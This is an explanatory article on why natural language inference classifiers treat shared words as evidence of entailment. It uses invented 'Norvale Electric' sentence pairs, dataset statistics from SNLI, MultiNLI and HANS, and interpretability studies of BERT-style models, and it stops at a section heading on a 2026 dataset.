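# Lexical-overlap shortcuts in natural language inference models: "Electric", "electrified" and the missed IPO

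## The inference task and two ways to get it wrong

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, which is taken as given. A system picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. An older name for the task is recognising textual entailment, which is also the name of a series of challenges that began with a workshop in Southampton in April 2005. The European research network PASCAL backed the workshop, and its name appears on the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005).

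Researchers took up the task partly because other problems reduce to it. Potts (2020) lists several in *Natural Language Inference*, a Stanford lecture handout. For example, a text and its paraphrase should each follow from the other, and a summary should follow from the original text.

Many models trained for NLI learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on most training examples but is not the rule the task requires. They treat words shared by both texts as a sign of entailment. This is a reasonable rough guide, because a statement that follows from a text is usually about the same things and often reuses the same words. It fails when the statement reuses the text's words but makes a different claim, or when it makes the same claim in other words.

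A single premise can illustrate all three labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave annotators the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" follows from the caption (entailment). "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral). "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same dogs at the same moment (contradiction). Many studies merge neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment, and test only whether the hypothesis follows.

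### What counts as following

"Follows" has a looser meaning here than in logic. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* restates Dagan and colleagues' 2006 definition, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. In one of Potts's examples, the premise is "James Byron Dean refused to move without blue jeans" and the hypothesis is "James Dean didn't dance without pants". The label is entailment because an ordinary reader would draw the inference, even though people sometimes refuse to do something and then do it anyway.

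Entailment also depends on the order of the sentences. "A turtle danced" entails "A turtle moved", but swapping them changes the label to neutral, because a turtle can move without dancing.

It is not fully settled how sure the reader has to be. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, ask whether a reasonable person would infer that the hypothesis *must* be true. They trace this wording back to Dagan's definition, but "must be" is a higher bar than that definition's "most likely". Two careful annotators applying these different standards will disagree on some pairs even if neither has misread anything.

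### The two datasets behind most classifiers

An NLI classifier is a model trained on labelled premise-hypothesis pairs to output one of the labels. Much of this training data has come from two large English collections.

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Almost all of its premises are photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read captions without seeing the photos and wrote three hypotheses for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. As a result, the three labels are about equally common.

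Captions also eased an old problem, which is that the correct label can depend on whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe one event, but are neutral if they describe two. Always assuming a single event gives odd results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about eating a sandwich for lunch. With captions, a worker could safely assume that both sentences described the same photo.

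SNLI was too narrow, because captions describe visible scenes and little else. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI), which kept SNLI's method but took the premises for its 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides, magazine articles and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training portion, so researchers can test a model on kinds of text it was not trained on. Premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI. The prompt told annotators to use only the given line and "what you know about the world", so background knowledge was part of the task from the start.

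Four more people labelled each pair in the test and development sets. The gold label, which is treated as correct in scoring, is the one chosen by at least three of the five people. All five agreed on about 58% of the pairs in both datasets, and about 2% had no majority. In SNLI, the annotators agreed least on neutral. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

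Some gold labels are therefore close calls. *MERGE* (2025), a test of how well NLI models handle small changes of wording, lists several from MultiNLI. In one, the premise describes a festival after which the town of Monte "regains normality for another 363 days", and the hypothesis calls Monte a normal place outside a period of devotion. Three annotators chose neutral and two chose entailment, so the gold label is neutral. *MERGE* considers entailment correct, which seems right. A model that answers "entailment" there is marked wrong for a sensible reading, so a single wrong answer on a benchmark is weak evidence of a shortcut.

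### From a sentence pair to three probabilities

A typical classifier today takes the premise and hypothesis together as one input. A neural network turns the words into numbers, adjusts each word's representation based on the others, and outputs three scores, one per label. According to its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning models, the classifier nli-deberta-v3-large was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI and outputs scores for contradiction, entailment and neutral. A line of code then picks the highest score. The neural models of 2015 instead compressed each sentence into its own list of 100 numbers before a small network compared the two.

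A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of label i is

p(i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

Suppose the scores are 1.5 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the prediction is entailment. Softmax never changes which label has the highest score, so code that outputs only the label can skip it.

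Training usually penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human label. In the example, the penalty is about 0.46 if the annotators chose entailment and about 1.47 if they chose neutral. An optimiser adjusts the network to reduce the penalty over hundreds of thousands of pairs. This procedure doesn't use Dagan's definition. The network is trained only on sentence pairs and labels, so it can learn any pattern that lowers the penalty, even one unrelated to what a reader would infer. Word overlap is such a pattern in SNLI and MultiNLI, since entailed hypotheses tend to share more words with their premises.

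### Pair A and pair B

Two constructed examples about an invented company, Norvale Electric, make the trouble concrete.

Pair A has the premise "Norvale Electric opened a plant in Ohio" and the hypothesis "Norvale electrified a plant in Ohio". The label is neutral. "Electric" in the premise is part of a name, and a firm with that name might sell power, build motors or make guitars. To electrify a plant is to bring electric power to it or to convert its machinery to run on electricity, and the premise reports neither. It doesn't exclude them either, so contradiction would be wrong as well. (The short form "Norvale" does no harm. Readers take it for the same company, much as they take "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Motors Corp" in another of Potts's examples.)

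Pair B has the premise "Norvale Electric held its IPO in 2019" and the hypothesis "Norvale Electric went public in 2019". An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, and a company that has held one has gone public. The label is entailment under both the strict and loose standards, though a reader needs to know what "IPO" means.

Pair B is less clear when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. A company can also go public by listing existing shares on an exchange without an offering, so "went public" does not strictly guarantee an IPO. An annotator who asks what is most likely would still choose entailment, while one who asks what must be true would choose neutral.

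### Word overlap and the two errors

To study the shortcut, researchers need a number for how many words two texts share. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define word overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

word overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|

Here h stands for the words of the hypothesis, p for the words of the premise, and the bars for "the number of". The formula divides only by the length of the hypothesis, so extra words in the premise don't lower the result.

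In pair A, the hypothesis has six words: Norvale, electrified, a, plant, in, Ohio. All but "electrified" occur in the premise, so the overlap is 5/6, or 0.83. In pair B, the six words are Norvale, Electric, went, public, in, 2019. "Went" and "public" are missing from the premise, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The formula counts only whole words, so "Electric" and "electrified" do not match. A model that works with pieces of words may well connect them.

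Now take a rule that predicts entailment whenever the overlap is above 0.75.

| | Word overlap | Correct label | Rule's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A: opened / electrified a plant | 0.83 | Neutral | Entailment | False entailment |
| Pair B: held its IPO / went public | 0.67 | Entailment | Non-entailment | Missed entailment |

The rule gets both wrong. One mistake is a false entailment, which means predicting entailment when the hypothesis does not follow, and the other is a missed entailment, which means predicting non-entailment when it does.

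No threshold classifies both pairs correctly, because the pair whose hypothesis does not follow from its premise has the higher overlap. A threshold of 0.6 gets pair B right and pair A wrong, and a threshold of 0.9 does the reverse. Any method that gets both right has to use something other than the count of shared words.

The formula also does not account for who did what. Rajaee and colleagues give the premise "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" with the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, where "man" refers only to the old man. The overlap is therefore 1.0, but the hypothesis does not follow. Conversely, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", although the two sentences share no words.

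Real systems have made both errors. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2015 that all the models they examined wrongly predicted entailment for a premise about a man in padded arm protection "being bitten by a German shepherd dog" and the hypothesis "A man bit a dog". The premise "A race car driver leaps from a burning car" does entail "A race car driver escaping danger", but their feature-based classifier and their best neural network both labeled the pair neutral. The formula gives 4/5, or 0.80, for the dog and 4/6, or 0.67, for the driver, so the 0.75 rule would have made the same two mistakes. This doesn't show that the models were following such a rule. Bowman and colleagues attributed the dog error to the models treating both sentences as having the same subject in the same role, and the driver error to a lack of world knowledge. These systems are also more than a decade old and far weaker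 than anything in use now.

The 0.75 rule is a toy, and later classifiers did not behave like it. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, on MultiNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs sorted by overlap. When every hypothesis word occurred in the premise, BERT showed a severe bias: it was right on 99.7% of entailment pairs but only 13.3% of non-entailment pairs. For overlaps from 0.8 up to but not including 1.0, which include pair A, it was right on 92.9% of entailment pairs and 83.0% of non-entailment pairs. From 0.6 to 0.8, which includes pair B, the figures were 85.2% and 86.2%. If such a classifier did take "Norvale Electric opened a plant" as support for "Norvale electrified a plant", five shared words out of six would be a weak explanation. The resemblance between "Electric" and "electrified", which the formula does not measure, would be worth checking first.

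## How a model can match "Electric" with "electrified"

The word-overlap formula does not capture the resemblance between "Electric" and "electrified", but a neural classifier may, because the words are alike in spelling, word family and topic.

### Spelling, word family and topic

Similarity in spelling is the easiest to measure. Both words start with the seven letters "electri". Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. It is 4 here, because turning "electric" into "electrified" means changing the final c to f and adding i, e and d. Another measure divides the number of distinct three-letter sequences the words share by the number found in either word. Both words contain ele, lec, ect, ctr and tri. "Electric" also contains ric, and "electrified" also contains rif, ifi, fie and ied. The words therefore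 share five of ten sequences, for a score of 0.5.

"IPO" contains a single sequence, ipo, which "went public" lacks, so their score is 0. As with word overlap, the pair whose hypothesis does not follow gets the higher score. Spelling can also mislead when words are unrelated, as with "eclectic", which is only 2 edits away from "electric" (insert a c, delete the r).

| Ignoring capitals | Shared opening letters | Edit distance | Three-letter sequences in common |
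|---|---|---|---|
| electric / electrified | 7 | 4 | 5 of 10 (0.5) |
| electric / eclectic | 1 | 2 | 2 of 10 (0.2) |
| IPO / went public | 0 | 10 | none (0) |

Words in the same family are related by grammar and meaning. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) defines derivational morphology as operations that change a word's meaning or part of speech. The ending "-ify" turns the adjective "electric" into the verb "electrify", and "-ed" puts the verb in the past tense. Language models learn such patterns. The same paper studied how the language model GPT-J forms nouns from adjectives. Where English usage varies, analogy with existing words accounted for the model's choices much better than the competing explanation did.

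"Electric" and "electrified" also share a topic, since both concern electricity and turn up in similar texts. The same is true of "IPO" and "went public" in pair B, which both appear in writing about companies and shares. Topic is the only one of these similarities that pair B has, so a model can't simply learn to ignore it. The model has to accept the association in pair B but reject it in pair A.

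The ordinary meaning of a name can influence what a language model writes. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this problem semantic leakage. When a prompt gave a man's name as Cedar, a Llama 2 model wrote that his friend lived in a treehouse. A Llama 3 model wrote that the friend of someone called Mercedes collected Mercedes cars as a hobby. The team wrote 109 prompts containing an irrelevant concept and compared each completion with one for a similar prompt without the concept. With no leakage, the completion for the prompt containing the concept would be closer to it in meaning about half the time. On one of three similarity measures, it was closer in 67% to 78% of cases across 13 GPT and Llama models.

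*Guilt by Association* (2026) repeated the exercise with nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rates stayed well above 50% even when the concept belonged to one person and the sentence to complete was about another. These completions are open-ended, so a treehouse is odd but not wrong. A classifier answers a fixed question, so the results make a false match on "Electric" plausible but don't establish it.

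### Pair A on its way through a classifier

According to Hugging Face, the classifier nli-deberta-v3-large is based on DeBERTa-v3-large. DeBERTa-v3-large is a transformer, a network that represents each piece of text as a list of numbers (a vector) and updates that list layer by layer.

The model reads text as subword tokens, each a whole word or part of one. In the BERT classifier described by Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, the input consists of a marker whose vector is later used for classification, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and another separator. Token boundaries need not follow the parts of a word. *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023) gives an example in which one tokenizer leaves "journalistic" whole but splits "relegates" into "releg" and "ates". Whether "Electric" and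 "electrified" share a token therefore depends on the tokenizer. If they do, the model has an exact match even though the words differ. The capital E should count against the match because it suggests a name, but some models discard capitals. Geiger and colleagues used the "uncased" version of BERT, which turns "Norvale Electric" into "norvale electric".

Next, the model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table that it learned during training. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, found that the starting vectors of RoBERTa and GPT-2 hold enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary, although neither model receives the letters of its tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds spelling directly, by averaging each token's learned vector with one computed from its first 16 bytes (for English, its first 16 characters). In such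 a model, the opening that "Electric" and "electrified" share could enter both vectors directly. The model cannot use context to block the match at this point, because the table has only one entry per token, and "Electric" gets the same entry in "Norvale Electric" as in "Electric cars sell well".

The model takes in context through attention, which each layer computes with several units called heads. A head scores every pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to mix information from other tokens into each token's vector. The vector for a word in the hypothesis can thus include information from the premise, which the task often requires. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes attention in NLI as a soft alignment that can match "tired" in the hypothesis with "need" and "sleep" in the premise. In pair A, it would be useful to align "electrified"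 with "opened", the verb it replaces, and harmful to align it with "Electric".

Research on search engines suggests how the harmful alignment could arise. Many search systems use a model of the same type, which reads a query and a document together and scores how relevant the document is. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, approximate a head's score for query token i and document token j as

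score(i, j) ≈ qᵀAd + xᵢᵀAyⱼ

The head learns the matrix A during training. The vector q represents what all query tokens have in common, and d represents the same for document tokens, so the first term reflects how readily the head connects the two texts in general. The vectors xᵢ and yⱼ represent the form and meaning of the two particular tokens. In heads that specialise in matching, the second term tends to be large when xᵢ and yⱼ are similar. They don't have to be identical, so "Electric" and "electrified" could score highly if training has placed their vectors close together.

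Attention within the premise would have to prevent this match by letting "Electric" take in information from "Norvale" and "opened", so that its vector can come to represent part of a name. But this may happen too late. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) examined three search models in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval*. They found attention heads that match identical tokens from the early to the middle layers, while matching by meaning in context came only in the last layers. If an NLI classifier works the same way, it could detect the resemblance between "Electric" and "electrified" before its vectors mark "Electric" as part of a name.

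*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) offers some support for an early phase dominated by word form. Li and Subramani trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's vectors, on 25 models including BERT and DeBERTa-v3-large. In English, accuracy at identifying a word's dictionary form started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, most steeply in models of BERT's type. But the probes did about as well when they had to memorise a random label for each word form, so the high early scores may reflect little real knowledge of word families. The result also does not cover this pair directly, because the dictionary form of "electrified" is "electrify", not "electric".

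In its last layers, the network gathers its evidence in the classification marker's vector. In the 2026 search study by Vast and colleagues, evidence of relevance first built up in the query's tokens and reached the marker only at the end, though not every model worked this way. Search needs only a general signal that the two texts match, since someone who types "Norvale electrified plant" may be happy with a page about Norvale Electric's new plant. For inference, the marker's vector has to encode the more specific fact that the premise describes no electrifying.

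A model can predict a label from the relation between two words even when the context reverses that relation. Geiger and colleagues wrote sentence pairs that differ in one noun, such as "plants" and "flowers". Holding flowers entails holding plants, but "not" reverses the direction, so *not* holding plants entails *not* holding flowers. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not" and on 2.2% of the pairs with it. It applied the relation between the nouns as if "not" were absent. After further training on negated examples, it reached 90.0% on negated pairs with new nouns, so the fault lay in the training data and not in BERT's design. Similarly, in pair A, a model would have to recognize that "Electric" is part of a name and disregard its match with "electrified".

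Finally, a small output layer computes the three label scores from the marker's vector. If the vector mostly reflects five exact matches and one near match, the model will predict entailment. For it to predict neutral, the difference between "opened" and "electrified" has to outweigh all six matches.

### Wording and meaning in newer models

Much of this account rests on BERT and on search models. For newer language models, the most direct evidence comes from Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They separate wording from meaning with groups of three sentences. One group starts from the anchor "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes". The paraphrase, "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes", keeps the meaning and changes much of the wording. The distractor changes "open" to "closed"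 and leaves the rest alone. A layer passes if the vectors for the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

dist(anchor, paraphrase) < min{dist(anchor, distractor), dist(paraphrase, distractor)}

In a version for pair A, the anchor could be "Norvale Electric opened a plant in Ohio", the paraphrase "Norvale Electric started up an Ohio factory" and the distractor "Norvale electrified a plant in Ohio".

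The researchers ran this test on every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The tests used 4,752 caption groups from the SugarCrepe++ dataset and 125,000 comparisons built from CounterFact, a set of factual statements. In the CounterFact comparisons, the distractor names a different person or thing.

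Failures occurred throughout the networks but were less common in the later layers. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of a network and helped in the second. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact but struggled with captions where only a relation or an attribute, such as colour or size, had changed. Pair A belongs with these harder cases because the company and the plant stay the same and only what the company did to the plant changes.

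Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to recover each token from its vector. Recovery was easiest in the first layers and hardest around the middle, where distractors also did the most damage. Scores on several standard tests of meaning dipped between about 40% and 60% of the way through the network. The failures may therefore come as much from a weak representation of meaning as from a strong trace of wording.

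The first of two case studies on practical effects examines automatic scores for summaries. For each of 500 documents, a language model wrote a text that reused the document's words but was about an unrelated subject. BERTScore, which compares token vectors, rated this text at least as high as the genuine summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model assigns to the summary, did so in 20%. Part of the 64% probably comes from BERTScore's formula. It pairs each token with the most similar token anywhere in the other text, which favors a text built from the document's own words.

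The second case study covers model editing, which means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one factual prompt while its other answers stay the same. The team made 2,000 consecutive edits to Llama-3-8B with a method called AlphaEdit, then tried prompts about other people and things. The model's most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edited one and 49.3% of those worded differently. The newly inserted kind of answer appeared among the top 50 candidates for 8.5% of the similarly worded prompts and 4.3% of the others. Shared wording made unintended changes more common, but the top token changed for about half of the prompts without it, so most of these changes must have another cause.

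This is good evidence that the vectors of recent models carry word form and that tools relying on them can go wrong as a result. Concluding that word form causes a given NLI error requires a fairly long inference. None of the models tested is an NLI classifier. The study also computes a vector for each sentence separately, while a classifier reads both sentences together and can compare them token by token. And the study's distractors reuse whole words, so they are better evidence about the five words that pair A's sentences share than about "Electric" and "electrified". Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show what information is recoverable and do not by themselves establish a causal mechanism.

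### Why an attention map is not an explanation

A plot of a classifier's attention weights for pair A might show a large weight linking "electrified" to "Electric". That weight shows only that one vector was computed partly from another, and the label may depend on information that reached the output through other parts of the network.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether attention heads that specialise in syntax control a model's output. Four heads in the small version of GPT-2 consistently attend from a verb to its subject. The researchers forced all four to attend to the wrong noun, so that in "The woman by the window is", they attended from "is" to "window". If these heads determined which noun the model treated as the subject, "dusty" should have become a likelier next word than "amused". On a scale where 1 means that the model continues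 as if the woman were the subject and 0 as if the window were, the average fell from 0.94 to only 0.72. On one of two measures, the effect was not reliably larger than that of doing the same to four random heads. The result shows that a head with an obvious speciality need not control the output, but the test used 48 sentences of one type and a small model from 2019, so the finding may not hold for a large classifier.

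Results from search models also suggest caution in treating attention as evidence of causal influence. When Vast and colleagues (2025) cut the attention between query and document in one direction at a time, a measure of ranking quality fell from 0.81 to 0.79 or 0.80, which was not statistically significant. A strikingly high attention weight is still a reason to run a causal test. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports a noisy but apparently significant correlation, in three language models, between where heads attend and how much they contribute causally to copying words or concepts.

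*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) ran such tests on NLI models by inserting vectors computed for one sentence pair into the computation for another. If those vectors hold the relation between two aligned phrases, the label should change accordingly, and for a subset of examples it did. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applied a refined version to a BERT classifier trained on the plants-and-flowers type of pair. At layer 9, assuming that the vectors store the relation between the two nouns predicted the effect of every swap on the training data, compared with 94% when assuming that they store the word itself. The equivalent test for pair A would replace the vector for "Electric" with the one for "Foods" in "Norvale Foods" and check whether the entailment score drops.

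## How training data make word overlap a cue for entailment

A network that can match "Electric" with "electrified" still has to learn how a match relates to the label. It learns this from the labelled pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI, where the crowdworkers' writing habits made shared words correlate with entailment.

### What crowdworkers write

A worker who needs a sentence that is definitely true given "Norvale Electric opened a plant in Ohio" can write one most quickly by deleting words, as in "Norvale Electric opened a plant." The shorter sentence adds no new words or facts, and it can hardly be wrong. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that workers may have overused word overlap in this way to save effort, and they call the preference for simple strategies rational.

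SNLI shows signs that workers wrote some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Entailed hypotheses also tend to be shorter, as deletion would make them. Sixty percent have seven tokens or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine.

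The instructions probably didn't teach workers to reuse words. SNLI's guidelines used a caption about two dogs running through a field as an example, and the entailed hypothesis, "There are animals outdoors", shares only "are" with it. This overlap of 0.25 is lower than that of either non-entailed hypothesis. Workers may instead have learned from the example to replace specific words with general ones, since "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

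Workers had little reason to write a non-entailed hypothesis using only the premise's words. A neutral hypothesis has to add something the premise leaves open, and workers often added a purpose clause ("to catch a stick") or a modifier such as "tall". For contradictions, they often used a negation such as "nobody" or an incompatible activity such as "sleeping". All of these usually introduce a new word. To avoid new words, a worker would have to rearrange the premise ("Ohio opened a plant in Norvale") or state as fact a clause that follows "if" or "said" in the premise. That takes more thought, and for many premises there is no natural way to do it.

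### Counting the exceptions in MultiNLI

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often the MultiNLI training set supports three versions of the shortcut. The lexical-overlap heuristic predicts entailment whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, in any order. The subsequence heuristic predicts it only if the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The constituent heuristic also requires that run to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

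| Heuristic | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples | How often "entailment" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

In MultiNLI, when all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, predicting entailment is right for 2,158 of 2,419 pairs (89%). Predicting entailment for every pair in the dataset would be right only about a third of the time. The 2,419 pairs include the subsequence pairs. Without those, the hypothesis reorders the premise's words or skips some, and predicting entailment is still right for 884 of 1,073 pairs (82%).

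In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a second rule (predict contradiction when a negation disappears) and keep the overlap rule for everything else. That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one in 3,000 of the 392,702 training examples. In one of them, the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

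These figures depend on how one counts words. In a subset of about 66,000 MultiNLI training examples that a simple model had trouble learning, Rajaee and colleagues found 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap. That is three times as many as McCoy and colleagues found in the whole training set, presumably because the two teams treat details such as punctuation or repeated words differently. The subset also contains nearly 5,600 non-entailed pairs with an overlap from 0.8 to just under 1, so a model trains on many more exceptions just below full overlap than at it.

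McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any dataset collected this way would have few exceptions, because exceptions are scarce in MultiNLI even though it covers several genres. The SNLI figures fit the conjecture, though SNLI was collected with almost the same procedure.

### How far full overlap moves a prediction

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The odds of entailment are its probability divided by the probability of non-entailment. Learning that a pair has full overlap changes them as follows:

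odds(entailment | full overlap) = odds(entailment) × P(full overlap | entailment) / P(full overlap | non-entailment)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. In SNLI, the three labels are about equally common, so the odds of entailment start at 1 to 2, or 0.5. With Gururangan and colleagues' figures, the likelihood ratio is 0.088/0.002 = 44. The new odds are 0.5 × 44 = 22, so this one feature raises the probability of entailment from 33% to 22/23, or about 96%. A program can compute the feature without understanding either sentence. The 0.2% is rounded, but any value from 0.15% to 0.25% gives a probability between 94% and 97%. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues' counts give odds of 2,158/261, or about 8.3, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 17.

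A classifier can account for overlap by adding the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to its entailment score. For SNLI, that is ln 44, or about 3.8. In the first section's softmax example, adding 3.8 raises the probability of entailment from 0.63 to 0.99. This adjustment is correct only if the classifier's other evidence is independent of overlap once the label is known. If the other evidence already reflects overlap, the classifier counts overlap twice.

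The absence of full overlap is much less informative. In SNLI, its likelihood ratio is 0.912/0.998, or 0.91, which barely changes the odds. A model that misses the entailment in pair B must therefore be using something finer than a yes-or-no test for full overlap.

Pair A has an overlap of 5/6, so a model that counts whole words would not treat it as full overlap. But if the model matches "electrified" with "Electric", every word in the hypothesis has a match in the premise, and the pair looks more like full overlap. That could matter a great deal. When Rajaee and colleagues ran their BERT test on RoBERTa, a closely related model, it correctly classified 92.7% of non-entailment pairs with an overlap from 0.8 to just under 1, but only 17.6% of those with full overlap.

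### Why the training loss barely registers the exceptions

Suppose that a model gives every full-overlap pair in MultiNLI an entailment probability of 0.892, the share for which entailment is correct. Its average penalty on these 2,419 pairs, with neutral and contradiction merged, is

−(0.892 × ln 0.892 + 0.108 × ln 0.108) ≈ 0.34.

This penalty would fall to zero if the model learned to tell every exception from every supporting example with complete certainty. But averaged over all 392,702 training examples, that reduction is only about 0.002. A model that applied the heuristic to these pairs and got everything else right would have 99.93% accuracy on the training set. An optimiser can lower the average penalty much more by improving the model's predictions on other examples.

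McCoy and colleagues argue more generally that when a heuristic usually gives the right output, the loss does little to make a model learn the harder cases. The model's design matters too. One model they tested ignores word order, so it can't learn to distinguish "The lawyer saw the actor" from "The actor saw the lawyer" however many examples it sees. BERT does have access to word order, and Min and colleagues suggest that it has learned much of the necessary syntax but that too few MultiNLI examples show that syntax matters for the label. In support of this, adding a few hundred training pairs with subject and object swapped also improved BERT's handling of some other constructions.

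### The shortcut comes first

Models rely on word overlap partly because exceptions are rare in the training data and partly because they learn this cue first. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the current penalty. A pretrained model can already match words, so training only has to connect that ability to the entailment score, which helps on many pairs at once. Working out who did what to whom, and what follows from it, requires combining several pieces of information. Once the model has used overlap to give the right label a probability of 0.99, the penalty on that pair is only about 0.01, so further training on it does little to teach the model a better reason for the same answer.

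In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) studied few-shot fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from a small number of labelled examples. They used the large version of RoBERTa and turned each premise and hypothesis into a fill-in-the-blank text, with the blank between them. They then compared the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the missing word. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words during pretraining, so it can attempt the task without any labelled pairs.

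The team then tested the model on MultiNLI and on HANS, a challenge set that McCoy and colleagues built from sentence templates. In HANS, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but half of the hypotheses do not follow from the premise. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 51.1% on MultiNLI and 62.6% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, it was 84.3% on MultiNLI but only 54.8% on HANS. In the part of HANS that targets the lexical-overlap heuristic, the model's accuracy rose to 100% on entailed pairs and fell below 10% on non-entailed ones.

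The overall score on HANS also fell with three other templates and three smaller models. When Utama and colleagues kept the same examples and varied the number of passes through them, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs dropped at once and then stayed roughly level. They conclude that the number of examples matters more than the number of training steps.

Rajaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT, and their results show how early the shortcut appears:

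| Training examples per label | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| 16 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 512 | 61.4% | 100% | 0.1% |

With 32 training examples per label, BERT already predicted entailment for almost every pair in HANS, although its accuracy on MultiNLI had risen by only five points. It wasn't predicting entailment for every MultiNLI pair, because that would have scored only about 35%.

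This speed is odd because, by McCoy and colleagues' count, 96 randomly chosen MultiNLI examples contain an average of only about 0.5 pairs that support the lexical-overlap heuristic and almost none that contradict it. If that count is roughly right, BERT can't have learned the rule from full-overlap pairs. It more likely learned that entailed hypotheses generally share more words with their premises, and extended that trend to full overlap. In a second experiment, Rajaee and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples from four levels of overlap. The bias was weaker at every sample size except the smallest, which is evidence that overlap in the sample plays a part, but the bias did not disappear, and the results varied widely between runs.

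Both teams conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning and not from pretraining, which is probably right. But BERT's scores before fine-tuning, 57.5% and 53.1%, are close to chance, and a model that guessed at random would also show no overlap bias. The large RoBERTa model is better evidence for Utama and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning destroys something useful, because its score of 62.6% is clearly above chance, though still modest.

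### SEA-NLI, a dataset from 2026

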